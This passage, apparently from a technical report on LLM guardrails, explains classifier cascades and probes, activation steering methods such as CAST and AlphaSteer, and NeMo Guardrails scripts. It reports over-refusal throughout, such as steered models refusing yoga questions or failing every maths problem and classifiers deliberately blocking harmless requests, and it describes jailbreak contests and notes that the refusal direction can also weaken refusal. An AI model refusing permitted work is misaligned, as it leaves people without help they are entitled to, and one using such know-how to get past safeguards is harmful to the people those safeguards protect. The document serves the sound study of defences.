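The total is 130 units of compute, of which the first stage uses 100, or 77%. Running the larger classifier on everything would take 300 units, about 2.3 times as much. In measurements, the earlier exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of 3 to the updated second-stage classifier alone. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself, a little less than the calculated 2.3.

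The first stage has the most room for further savings. Making it free would save 100 of the 130 units, while halving the share of escalated traffic would save 15.

### A probe as the first stage

A linear probe adds almost no compute. It reuses activations that Claude already computes while reading a prompt and writing a reply, so it doesn't need a second language model to process the text.

At each token t, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

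z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers, W is the list of weights, b is the constant, and z_t is the raw score. The standard formula p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t)) converts this score to a probability of harm, so a score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, and in a system that cuts replies off, one stray high score could stop a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, well on the harmless side. If all sixteen score 1, the average is 1, so weak but steady evidence can outweigh an isolated spike. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

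Training is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. If two conversations share the same opening and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary training method would push the probe towards a 50% score throughout the harmless opening, since half of the examples that begin this way are labelled "harmful".

The solution is to weight the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. Each token's weight is proportional to exp(z), where z is its averaged score, so if three tokens in an exchange score −4, 0 and 3, they receive about 0.1%, 4.7% and 95.2% of the weight. The probe can then score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange low with almost no penalty, provided that it scores the harmful part high. In a harmless exchange, any high score receives nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly.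 This matches how the system works in production, where one false alarm can end a reply.

For a protected model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A small external model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe performed well despite using little compute. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. It stopped more attacks than the cascade's first-stage model and nearly as many as the second-stage model, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The best version, which used every layer, let through about 1.4% of attacks. Its weakness was that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

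Probes also tie the safeguard to one model, so Anthropic must train a new probe for each model that it protects.

### Combining the scores

In the final system, described in January 2026, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The probe also contributes to the final decision:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both inputs are raw scores, so they can be negative, and a classifier score that is negative enough can outweigh a positive probe score. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0 and the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. If the classifier's score is −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the reply continues. If the classifier's score is −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the system blocks the exchange even though the classifier alone would have let it pass.

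Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier works because they make different mistakes. Their rankings of jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of the two external classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two external ones. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights using the same exchanges on which they reported these results. This would normally overstate how well a combination performs, but the effect is probably small here because equal weights did almost as well.

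The earlier calculation accurately predicts the reduction in compute. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5 escalations per 100 exchanges at 3 units each, the total falls from 130 units to 16.5, a factor of 7.9. The published compute figures fall by the same factor, from 27.8 to 3.5.

| System | Compute, with the rebuilt first system as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand red-team queries | Refusal rate on production traffic |
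|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt first system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The compute column covers only the safeguards, so 3.5 doesn't mean that running Claude takes 3.5% more compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic. If the old overhead was still near 24%, 3.5% of that would be about 0.8%, which is consistent with the reported figure.

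### What the refusal rates measure

The rebuilt first system refused 0.073% of production traffic, about a fifth of the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the two figures describe different classifiers under different settings. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues allowed the chemical-weapons version to refuse up to 5% of single-message WildChat queries and an extra 0.5% of longer conversations. Their 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the rebuilt version to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat and measured its refusals in the first week after deployment. The rebuilt version also had a different constitution and protected a later Claude model.

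Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct if the starting point is 0.38%. Compared with the rebuilt system, the drop is about 32%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the cascade before it, so the probe mainly reduced compute.

The 0.05% is a flag rate, which counts both correct and false flags. Anthropic's post calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate, but calculating that requires someone to establish which flagged exchanges were harmless. If the system flags 500 exchanges in a million and 90 of those flags are correct, the other 410 are false and the false-positive rate is about 0.041%. If 360 are correct, the rate is about 0.014%. The flag rate is therefore an approximate upper limit on the false-positive rate. It doesn't measure recall, since a classifier that never flags anything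 would have a flag rate of zero.

A few users can also face a much higher flag rate than the average over all traffic. If scientific questions made up 1% of traffic and received every flag, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean the system flagged 5% of them. Flags are probably less concentrated than that, but the 2025 classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, and the probe had a similar weakness.

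### How much the red-teaming proves

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the rebuilt first system's rate of 0.0187. If the final system had that same rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none.

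Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old system's rate. If all the systems were equally robust, the old one would have a share of the vulnerabilities this large by chance about one time in twenty. Reading prompt and reply together therefore probably helped, but the data can't establish that the final system is more robust than the cascade or the plain exchange classifier.

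Even these calculations wrongly treat attempts as independent, since one person may send thousands of queries while refining a single idea. The contests also changed between systems. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the marking scheme, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped attackers, but Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from looking for or reporting partial successes.

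Results also depend on who is attacking. Nobody in the paid contest found an attack that got past the cascade and drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Contestants found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but this was the same kind of contest, so similar experts might well succeed against it.

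### The same design applied to cybersecurity

By June 2026, Anthropic had extended the design to cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes its use in Claude Fable 5, which is on general release. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. A probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a trained classifier, and the two together decide whether to block. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model uses software tools. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on software, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

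Anthropic's own apps now send a flagged request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it, and they tell the user about the switch. Claude's programming interface blocks flagged requests by default, but companies that build on it can opt into the same arrangement. This makes a false alarm less disruptive for the user, much as the bank's polite redirection does.

Red-teaming of the cyber safeguards gave mixed results:

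- A public contest produced two successful attacks on single tasks and no universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts. Participants worked against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and couldn't use highly automated methods.
- Anthropic's automated red-teamer completed 5% of its test tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days it could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task, but not reliable completion of long ones.

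Anthropic expects these classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts and plans to update them when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports an early test of this approach, in which a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures performance against a known technique, not against new ones.

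The greater caution also affects users with harmless requests. In a post on the redeployment, Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests. It calls this zone a "safety margin" and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The 0.05% measured on Sonnet 4.5 therefore can't be assumed to hold for Fable 5. Anthropic later updated its biology classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests. The classifiers on the newer Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

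Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that for 11 months Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover exchanges between its models and contractors. Anthropic disclosed this gap in its August 2026 risk report. None of the refusal or vulnerability rates above would have revealed it, because they describe traffic that the classifiers did screen.

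Anthropic has since added a check that runs after Claude replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation it has just had. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. On Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for automatic blocking, but each assessment includes a priority score, so human reviewers can start with the most serious cases. According to the paper, since June 2026 the check has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

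## Conditional activation steering: changing the model's internal state as it answers

Steering edits a model's activations, which the probe in Anthropic's system only reads. A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, every layer receives a list of numbers (the activations), adds to it and passes the result on. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the list has 4,096 numbers. The last layer's list determines the next token, so a change made halfway through the layers affects what the model writes. A steering vector is a list of the same length that a developer adds to the activations at one or more layers. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and the developer can remove the vector at any time.

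### One vector that makes a model refuse

The simplest recipe needs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The developer runs the model on both, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

If each list had only two numbers and the averages were (2, 5) and (1, 1), r would be (1, 4). Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual prompts, and subtracting removes what the two sets share.

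In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with 128 prompts of each kind. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and for each token position between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on 64 further prompts while otherwise changing the model least. They repeated the procedure on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the chosen vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga for physical health on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The vector can also be used to weaken refusal, which makes it useful to attackers as well as developers.

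A guardrail that refuses questions about yoga is useless, but a better vector might help. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 vectors from different kinds of request, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. The vectors differed in direction, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

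The vectors had nearly the same effect on what the models refused. Joad and colleagues tested each vector on three models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would score 50%. At the reported strengths, accuracy was between 47.5% and 53.5% in all 33 combinations of vector and model. In 30 of them, the model refused at least 90% of the harmful prompts and at least 90% of the harmless ones.

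The choice of vector did change how the models refused. Some vectors produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers, while the vector derived from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Our bank might therefore find a vector that makes refusals sound like referrals to a licensed adviser, but it would still need a way to decide which customers receive those refusals.

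### Steering only when a condition holds

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, supplied that decision. Their method, CAST, comes from IBM Research and the University of Pennsylvania and uses two vectors. The behaviour vector, v, produces the refusal. The condition vector, c, represents a kind of request, such as a harmful one. With h as the model's activations at a layer, the formula is:

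h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here proj_c h is the projection of h onto c, the part of h that lies along c. The function sim is cosine similarity, which measures how much of h lies in that direction. The function f equals 1 if the similarity is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and α is the strength of the steering.

Take a model with two activations, h = (3, 4), and a condition vector c = (1, 0). The calculation goes as follows:

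1. The projection of h onto c keeps only the first number, which gives (3, 0).
2. The similarity is (3 × 3 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 3) = 0.6, where 5 and 3 are the lengths of the two vectors.
3. With a threshold of 0.5, the condition holds and the switch is 1.
4. With a strength of 2 and v = (0, 1), the method adds (0, 2), and h becomes (3, 6).

With a threshold of 0.7, the switch would be 0 and h would stay at (3, 4). The score measures how closely h lines up with c in either direction, so activations of (−3, 4) would also score 0.6.

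Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the useful thresholds vary widely. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, Lee and colleagues treated a prompt as harmful if its similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048, while for Zephyr they treated it as harmful if its similarity at layer 2 was above 0.558. Harmful prompts can fall above or below the threshold because layers represent the same condition differently.

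CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, the system adds the behaviour vector for every token of the reply. CAST acts inside the model, but like other input checks it tests only the prompt, so it won't intervene if a customer asks a harmless question about funds and the reply goes on to recommend one.

### Making the vectors and choosing the settings

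Lee and colleagues replaced the simple subtraction with principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. They first centred the activations of contrasting examples so that this line would mainly separate the two kinds of example.

The refusal vector comes from 10,000 pairs of examples, made by combining 100 everyday instructions with 100 pairs of typical reply openings, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". Both halves of a pair contain the same instruction, so the difference between them reflects refusing and not the topic. The condition vector comes from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories, each paired with a random everyday instruction.

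The condition has three settings: the layer at which to check, the threshold, and whether a prompt must score above or below it. A program tries combinations of these in the first half of the model's layers and keeps the one with the highest F1 on the training prompts. Lee and colleagues chose the layers and strength for the refusal vector partly by hand. In Hermes 2 Pro, they added it at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24, well after the check, with a strength of 1.7. Too little strength has no effect and too much makes the text incoherent. The right strength varies widely between models. It was 1.1 for Zephyr and 26 for Danube 3, a model with 4 billion parameters.

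Most of these experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and the search takes up most of that time. Extra examples stop helping fairly soon, probably because the method relies on distinctions the model already makes.

### The condition is a classifier

The condition is a classifier, closely related to a probe, that takes a prompt's activations and returns yes or no. It therefore has a threshold, a recall and a false-positive rate. The steering vector affects only what happens after the classifier has decided.

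Suppose the bank makes two condition vectors, one for planning crimes and one for requests for personal investment advice. In each case, a score above the threshold triggers refusal. With invented scores, its messages might come out like this:

| Message | Crime score (threshold 0.05) | Advice score (threshold 0.04) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I block my lost card? | 0.01 | 0.02 | Normal answer |
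| Help me forge an identity document. | 0.08 | 0.01 | Refusal |
| Should I move $20,000 into a technology fund? | 0.02 | 0.06 | Refusal |
| What is an exchange-traded fund? | 0.01 | 0.05 | Refusal, wrongly |

The last row is a false positive. To fix it, the bank would have to raise the advice threshold or make a new condition vector using harmless examples that include general questions about funds. Changing the refusal vector wouldn't help.

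The third row has a different problem. The bank wants to offer this customer an adviser, but the vector produces a refusal. The bank could look for a behaviour vector that produces referrals, or it could drop the steering and use the condition to trigger a scripted reply, which would be easier to approve because its wording never changes. If an application needs only a fixed message, steering adds little to the classifier that controls it.

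CAST stands out more for how easily developers can combine rules. Lee and colleagues made condition vectors for five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, health advice and crime planning. They combined these vectors into rules such as "if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse". Adding a category to a rule requires a new vector and threshold but no retraining.

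Reversing the comparison turns a ban into a restriction to one subject, such as "if the prompt is not about legal advice, refuse". This also worked on four categories not used to make the vectors, including financial advice. It worked less well when the permitted subject resembled the forbidden ones. A restriction to hate speech blocked other subjects better than a restriction to legal opinions, because hate speech is less like the other categories. The bank could probably use such a rule to keep its assistant from writing poems or diagnosing rashes. The question about the technology fund is much closer to banking, so the bank would still need a separate rule for it.

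### Refusal rates on seven models

Lee and colleagues tested the general condition for harmfulness on 450 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench benchmark and 500 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always added | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
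| Qwen 1.5, 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3, 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo, 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr, 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro, 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil, 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5, 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

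Adding the condition keeps most of the added refusals of harmful prompts, while cutting refusals of harmless ones from between 46% and 99% to between 2% and 7%. Models with little safety training gain the most. Hermes 2 Pro with conditional steering refuses about as much as Llama 2 13B does without steering. Meta trained Llama 2 13B to refuse, and it declined 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Qwen 1.5 32B already refused most of the harmful prompts and gained only six points.

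Even the low rates would be too high for many applications. The smallest Qwen model refused none of the harmless prompts without steering and 2.2% with CAST. If the bank received a million messages and 100 were harmful, that rate would mean about 22,000 wrong refusals for around 91 correct ones. The threshold search doesn't account for how rare harmful messages would be, because it maximises F1 on training data in which half the prompts are harmful.

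The test was also fairly easy. A program had written the harmful training prompts by varying prompts from Sorry-Bench, which also supplied the test prompts. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions that barely resembled anything dangerous. The scoring was generous too. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a word such as "harm", "illegal" or "consequences", so a model that gave the forbidden help but warned that it was illegal would have counted as refusing.

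### Zero per cent in mathematics

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested CAST on mathematics problems, a kind of harmless material that Lee and colleagues had not tried. They ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH. Without steering, the models solved 79% to 96% of GSM8K and 44% to 67% of MATH. With CAST, all three scored 0% on both.

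Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the condition, which apparently classified the problems as malicious. Yet the same models with CAST answered most questions from XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Llama answered 90.0% of them, compared with 92.4% without steering. The mathematics problems were likely misclassified because the condition separates harmful requests from everyday instructions, and they resemble neither. The training data doesn't determine which side of the threshold such prompts fall on.

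A bad condition can be only part of the explanation. When Sheng and colleagues added their own refusal vector to every prompt, with no condition, Llama still solved 65% of GSM8K and 37% of MATH. In their version of CAST, the refusal vector must also have been strong enough to prevent every correct answer once the condition was met.

Their alternative, AlphaSteer, has no switch. It calculates a different steering vector for each prompt by multiplying the activations by a learned table of numbers, or matrix:

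h′ = h + λ · Δ · P · h

P and Δ are matrices, and λ is the steering strength. P removes every component of the activations that harmless prompts produce. Δ then maps what remains to the refusal vector.

Suppose the activations of all harmless examples lie along the horizontal axis, at points such as (3, 0) and (−1, 0). P then sets the first number to 0 and keeps the second. A harmful prompt at (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and training fits Δ to turn (0, 4) into a refusal vector, say (1, 2). A harmless prompt at (3, 0) becomes (0, 0). Multiplying (0, 0) by any matrix gives (0, 0), so the method adds nothing and the model answers as usual.

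The directions that P keeps are called the null space of the harmless activations. In real models, harmless activations have at least a small component in almost every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the smallest components as if they were empty. The added vector is therefore close to zero for harmless prompts, but only if they resemble the harmless examples. In the two-dimensional case, an unusual harmless prompt at (3, 1) would become (0, 1) and receive a quarter of the full push towards refusal.

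Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer, their own method, on three models. It left all three within two points of their unsteered accuracy on MATH and slightly improved Llama's accuracy on GSM8K. Across seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful questions, the models resisted an average of 21% to 48% of attempts without steering, 67% to 81% with CAST and 92% to 98% with AlphaSteer. Sheng and colleagues did not test larger models or models that reason at length before answering.

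### Checking every token

CAST turns steering on or off once for a whole reply. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small classifier to set the strength of steering for each token. If full steering would move the activations from (3, 4) to (3, 6) and the classifier returns 0.25, they move a quarter of the way, to (3, 4.5). The researchers, at Apple and the Autonomous University of Barcelona, trained the classifier on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They then tuned the overall strength of each steering method within the same limit on how much ability the model could lose, and the methods reduced toxic output more with per-token scaling than without it.

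*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the correction at each token. Its system, BarrierSteer, trains small neural networks on activations from safe and unsafe replies. Each network computes a barrier, a score that is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. If the score turns negative during a reply, the system calculates the smallest change to the model's next step that moves the activations back towards safety.

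For example, suppose a barrier equals 5 minus the second activation, so that a second activation above 5 is unsafe. The activations were (3, 4) at the previous token and are now (3, 6), which gives a score of −1. BarrierSteer cancels the move in the unsafe direction, returning the second activation to 4, and then subtracts an amount proportional to the violation. At a strength of 0.01, the activations become (3, 3.99), and at a strength of 1 they become (3, 3). CAST would add the same vector however large the violation was.

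Tran and colleagues tested four models against nine types of attack and a tenth, adaptive attack that is optimised against the defended model. Each cell shows the percentage without steering, followed by the percentage with BarrierSteer at a strength of 0.01.

| Model | Success of nine attack types | Success of adaptive attack | XSTest prompts wrongly refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
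| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The near-zero rates in the first column are for familiar attacks, because Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on the same nine types, with different harmful requests. They did not train on the adaptive attack, so it is a better guide to how the system would handle a new type of attack. On Gemma it still succeeded about half the time, and the result varied greatly between the five training runs.

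Three of the models stayed useful, as the paper claims, but Qwen2 1.5B lost nearly half its accuracy on GSM8K. Steering too strongly probably didn't cause the drop, since accuracy was still only 13.0% at a tenth of the strength. Three other steering methods in the same comparison scored between 12.4% and 13.1% on this model, so the cause may be something in the set-up they all shared.

Stronger steering gives more protection but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2 1.5B, raising the steering strength from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of the adaptive attack from 25% to 3%. But wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 29% to 77%, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

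The correction itself contributed to the protection. Attacks succeeded considerably more often when Tran and colleagues used the same barriers only to decide when to add a fixed vector. Their main comparison doesn't include a guardrail that ends the reply when the barrier turns negative, so it can't show whether steering works better than blocking. Speed is less of a concern, as the correction took 2.4 milliseconds for each token that needed one.

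Like CAST's conditions, barriers can be combined. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 categories of harm. Without steering, Qwen2 1.5B gave harmful replies to 22.8% of test prompts from these categories. A single barrier cut this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together cut it to 0.9%.

### Damage to neighbouring requests

A steering method can pass general tests and still refuse harmless requests that resemble the ones it is meant to stop. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *PatchBench*. They collected 400 harmful prompts that models had answered, 50 for each of eight models. For each prompt, a language model wrote 19 variants with the same harmful purpose and 10 similar but harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts kept the original's structure, and the other five reused its dangerous words in an innocent context.

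Requests similar to the bank's forgery request might include "Help me replace a lost identity document" and "How does the bank spot forged documents?", both of which customers have good reason to make.

Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods on four of the models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. AdaSteer, the only one not described above, combines two vectors and recalculates the strength of each for every prompt. WildGuard classified each reply as a refusal or not. The table gives averages over the four models.

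| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| Refusal vector always added | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 points |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 points |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 points |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 points |

With CAST, the models refused about a fifth of the harmless neighbours, compared with 2% to 7% of everyday instructions in Lee and colleagues' tests. MMLU scores barely reflect these refusals, so a developer who checked only general ability would conclude that CAST had done no harm. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, while the share of neighbours answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%.

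The type of mistake also varied. On Llama, AlphaSteer rarely refused a harmless prompt because of its vocabulary but often refused one structured like a harmful request. CAST made more structure-related mistakes on Llama and more vocabulary-related mistakes on Gemma 3 4B. A bank that tested its guardrail only with innocent uses of words such as "forged" could miss wrongful refusals caused by a prompt's structure.

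### Why the results conflict

The 0% in mathematics is hard to reconcile with a loss of 1.3 points on MMLU. Differences between models can't fully explain the discrepancy, because both papers tested CAST on Llama 3.1 8B. Canesse and colleagues built a separate condition vector for each model, partly from harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse. They then chose the threshold on a validation set that included harmless prompts resembling harmful ones, which should favour a more selective condition. They also tested on MMLU, where the model chooses between given answers, and did not run the mathematics benchmarks, which require a worked solution.

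The results from Apple are also inconclusive. On three small models, CAST lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.7 points, but Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues had considered only settings at which MMLU fell by no more than 3%, so a collapse could not have appeared in their table. Together, the three papers suggest that the failure in mathematics isn't inherent in CAST. They also show that a condition can work on one kind of harmless text and fail completely on another.

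Results for AlphaSteer are also mixed. Sheng and colleagues found almost no loss of ability, whereas Canesse and colleagues found losses of about 10 points on MMLU for Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the one model in both studies, the loss was only 2.5 points, so the choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement. The harmless examples may explain another part, because AlphaSteer protects prompts that resemble them and the two papers used different collections. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add that the method has to learn a matrix with nearly 17 million entries per layer for a model with 4,096 activations, and that it can overfit when there are few examples.

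Rankings can also reverse on a larger model. Canesse and colleagues repeated their test on the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout. AlphaSteer had been among the gentlest methods on the small models, but on Scout it did the most damage, leaving only 74.8% of harmless neighbours answered. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt, the crudest method, left 94.5% answered and raised refusals of harmful prompts from 18.0% to 62.5%. This is far more selective than Joad and colleagues' results would suggest, perhaps because Joad and colleagues steered almost to the point of universal refusal. Weaker steering may mainly affect prompts that the model was already close to refusing. CAST left 94.6% of the neighbours answered on Scout but refused only 44.6% of the harmful prompts. Compared with steering every prompt, its condition reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 18 points and spared almost no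 additional harmless requests.

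## NeMo Guardrails: scripted steps around the model

Unlike steering, a structured pipeline works entirely outside the model, so our bank could use one with almost any supplier's model. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that NVIDIA introduced in 2023, receives each customer message and controls what is sent to the model and what the customer sees.

The design borrows from older customer-service chatbots, whose developers listed every kind of request in advance and wrote a reply for each. This gave tight control, but it took a lot of work, and the chatbots couldn't handle unlisted requests. Rebedea and colleagues kept the scripts and used a language model to handle requests the scripts don't cover.

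### From message to reply in three stages

Developers write the scripts in Colang, a small language that mixes English with elements of the programming language Python. For each message, the toolkit goes through three stages:

1. It asks the model to restate the message as a short standard phrase, such as "ask about lost card".
2. It chooses the next step. If a script covers the phrase, the toolkit follows the script. Otherwise it asks the model to propose a step.
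3. It produces a reply for that step. If the developer has supplied a fixed text, the toolkit uses it, and if not, the model writes the reply.

For the first stage, the developer supplies a few example customer messages for each standard phrase. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the toolkit finds the five examples closest in meaning to the new message and puts them in the prompt, together with the conversation so far. The bank would need that history because a customer might ask several questions about funds and then "Which one would you pick?" Without the earlier messages, the model couldn't tell that this is a request for investment advice.

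The model can also write a phrase that isn't on the developer's list, and in the second stage it can propose a step that no script contains. In an example from Rebedea and colleagues, a travel-booking system has a script for bus tickets, and the model should propose similar steps if a user wants to book a flight.

The NVIDIA study that divided guardrails into three families called this one "structured reasoning", probably because of its three stages. Rebedea and colleagues describe these stages as a form of chain of thought, meaning reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model does little reasoning in the ordinary sense, since it writes a label and a step instead of an argument. But the label is short and standard, so the toolkit can look it up in the developer's scripts, which would be much harder with a paragraph of free-form reasoning.

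### A script for investment advice

The bank's rule on investment advice needs only a few lines of Colang:

```
define user ask for investment advice
  "Should I put my savings into shares?"
  "Which of these funds is best for me?"
  "Is this a good time for me to buy gold?"

define bot offer licensed adviser
  "I can't recommend investments, but a licensed adviser can. Shall I arrange a call?"

define flow investment advice
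  user ask for investment advice
  bot offer licensed adviser
```

The first block defines a standard phrase and gives three examples of it. The second contains the reply. The third is a flow, Colang's term for a sequence of steps, which connects the phrase to the reply. A longer flow could wait for the customer to accept and then run a program that books the call.

Suppose the bank has no other scripts. Its three messages might go through the toolkit as follows, with plausible phrases for the two that no script covers:

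| Message | Standard phrase | Source of next step | Source of reply | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I block my lost card? | ask how to block card | Model | Model | 3 |
| Should I move $20,000 into a technology fund? | ask for investment advice | Script | Fixed text | 1 |
| Help me forge an identity document. | ask for forged document | Model | Model | 3 |

The question about the technology fund needs the fewest calls, because the model only has to produce the standard phrase. The customer also gets the exact wording the bank approved.

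This script does not protect against the request for a forged document. The model will probably propose a refusal as the next step, but only because its developer trained it to refuse. The bank could write a flow for forgery or add a check on incoming messages. If that check takes one model call and flags the forgery request, the toolkit can stop there, which reduces that message from three calls to one. The check would add a call to each of the other two messages, bringing them to four and two calls respectively.

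The script also doesn't control the model's replies to other questions. "What is an exchange-traded fund?" should take the unscripted path, where the model could explain the term correctly and then recommend a particular fund. The bank would need a check on the reply to catch that.

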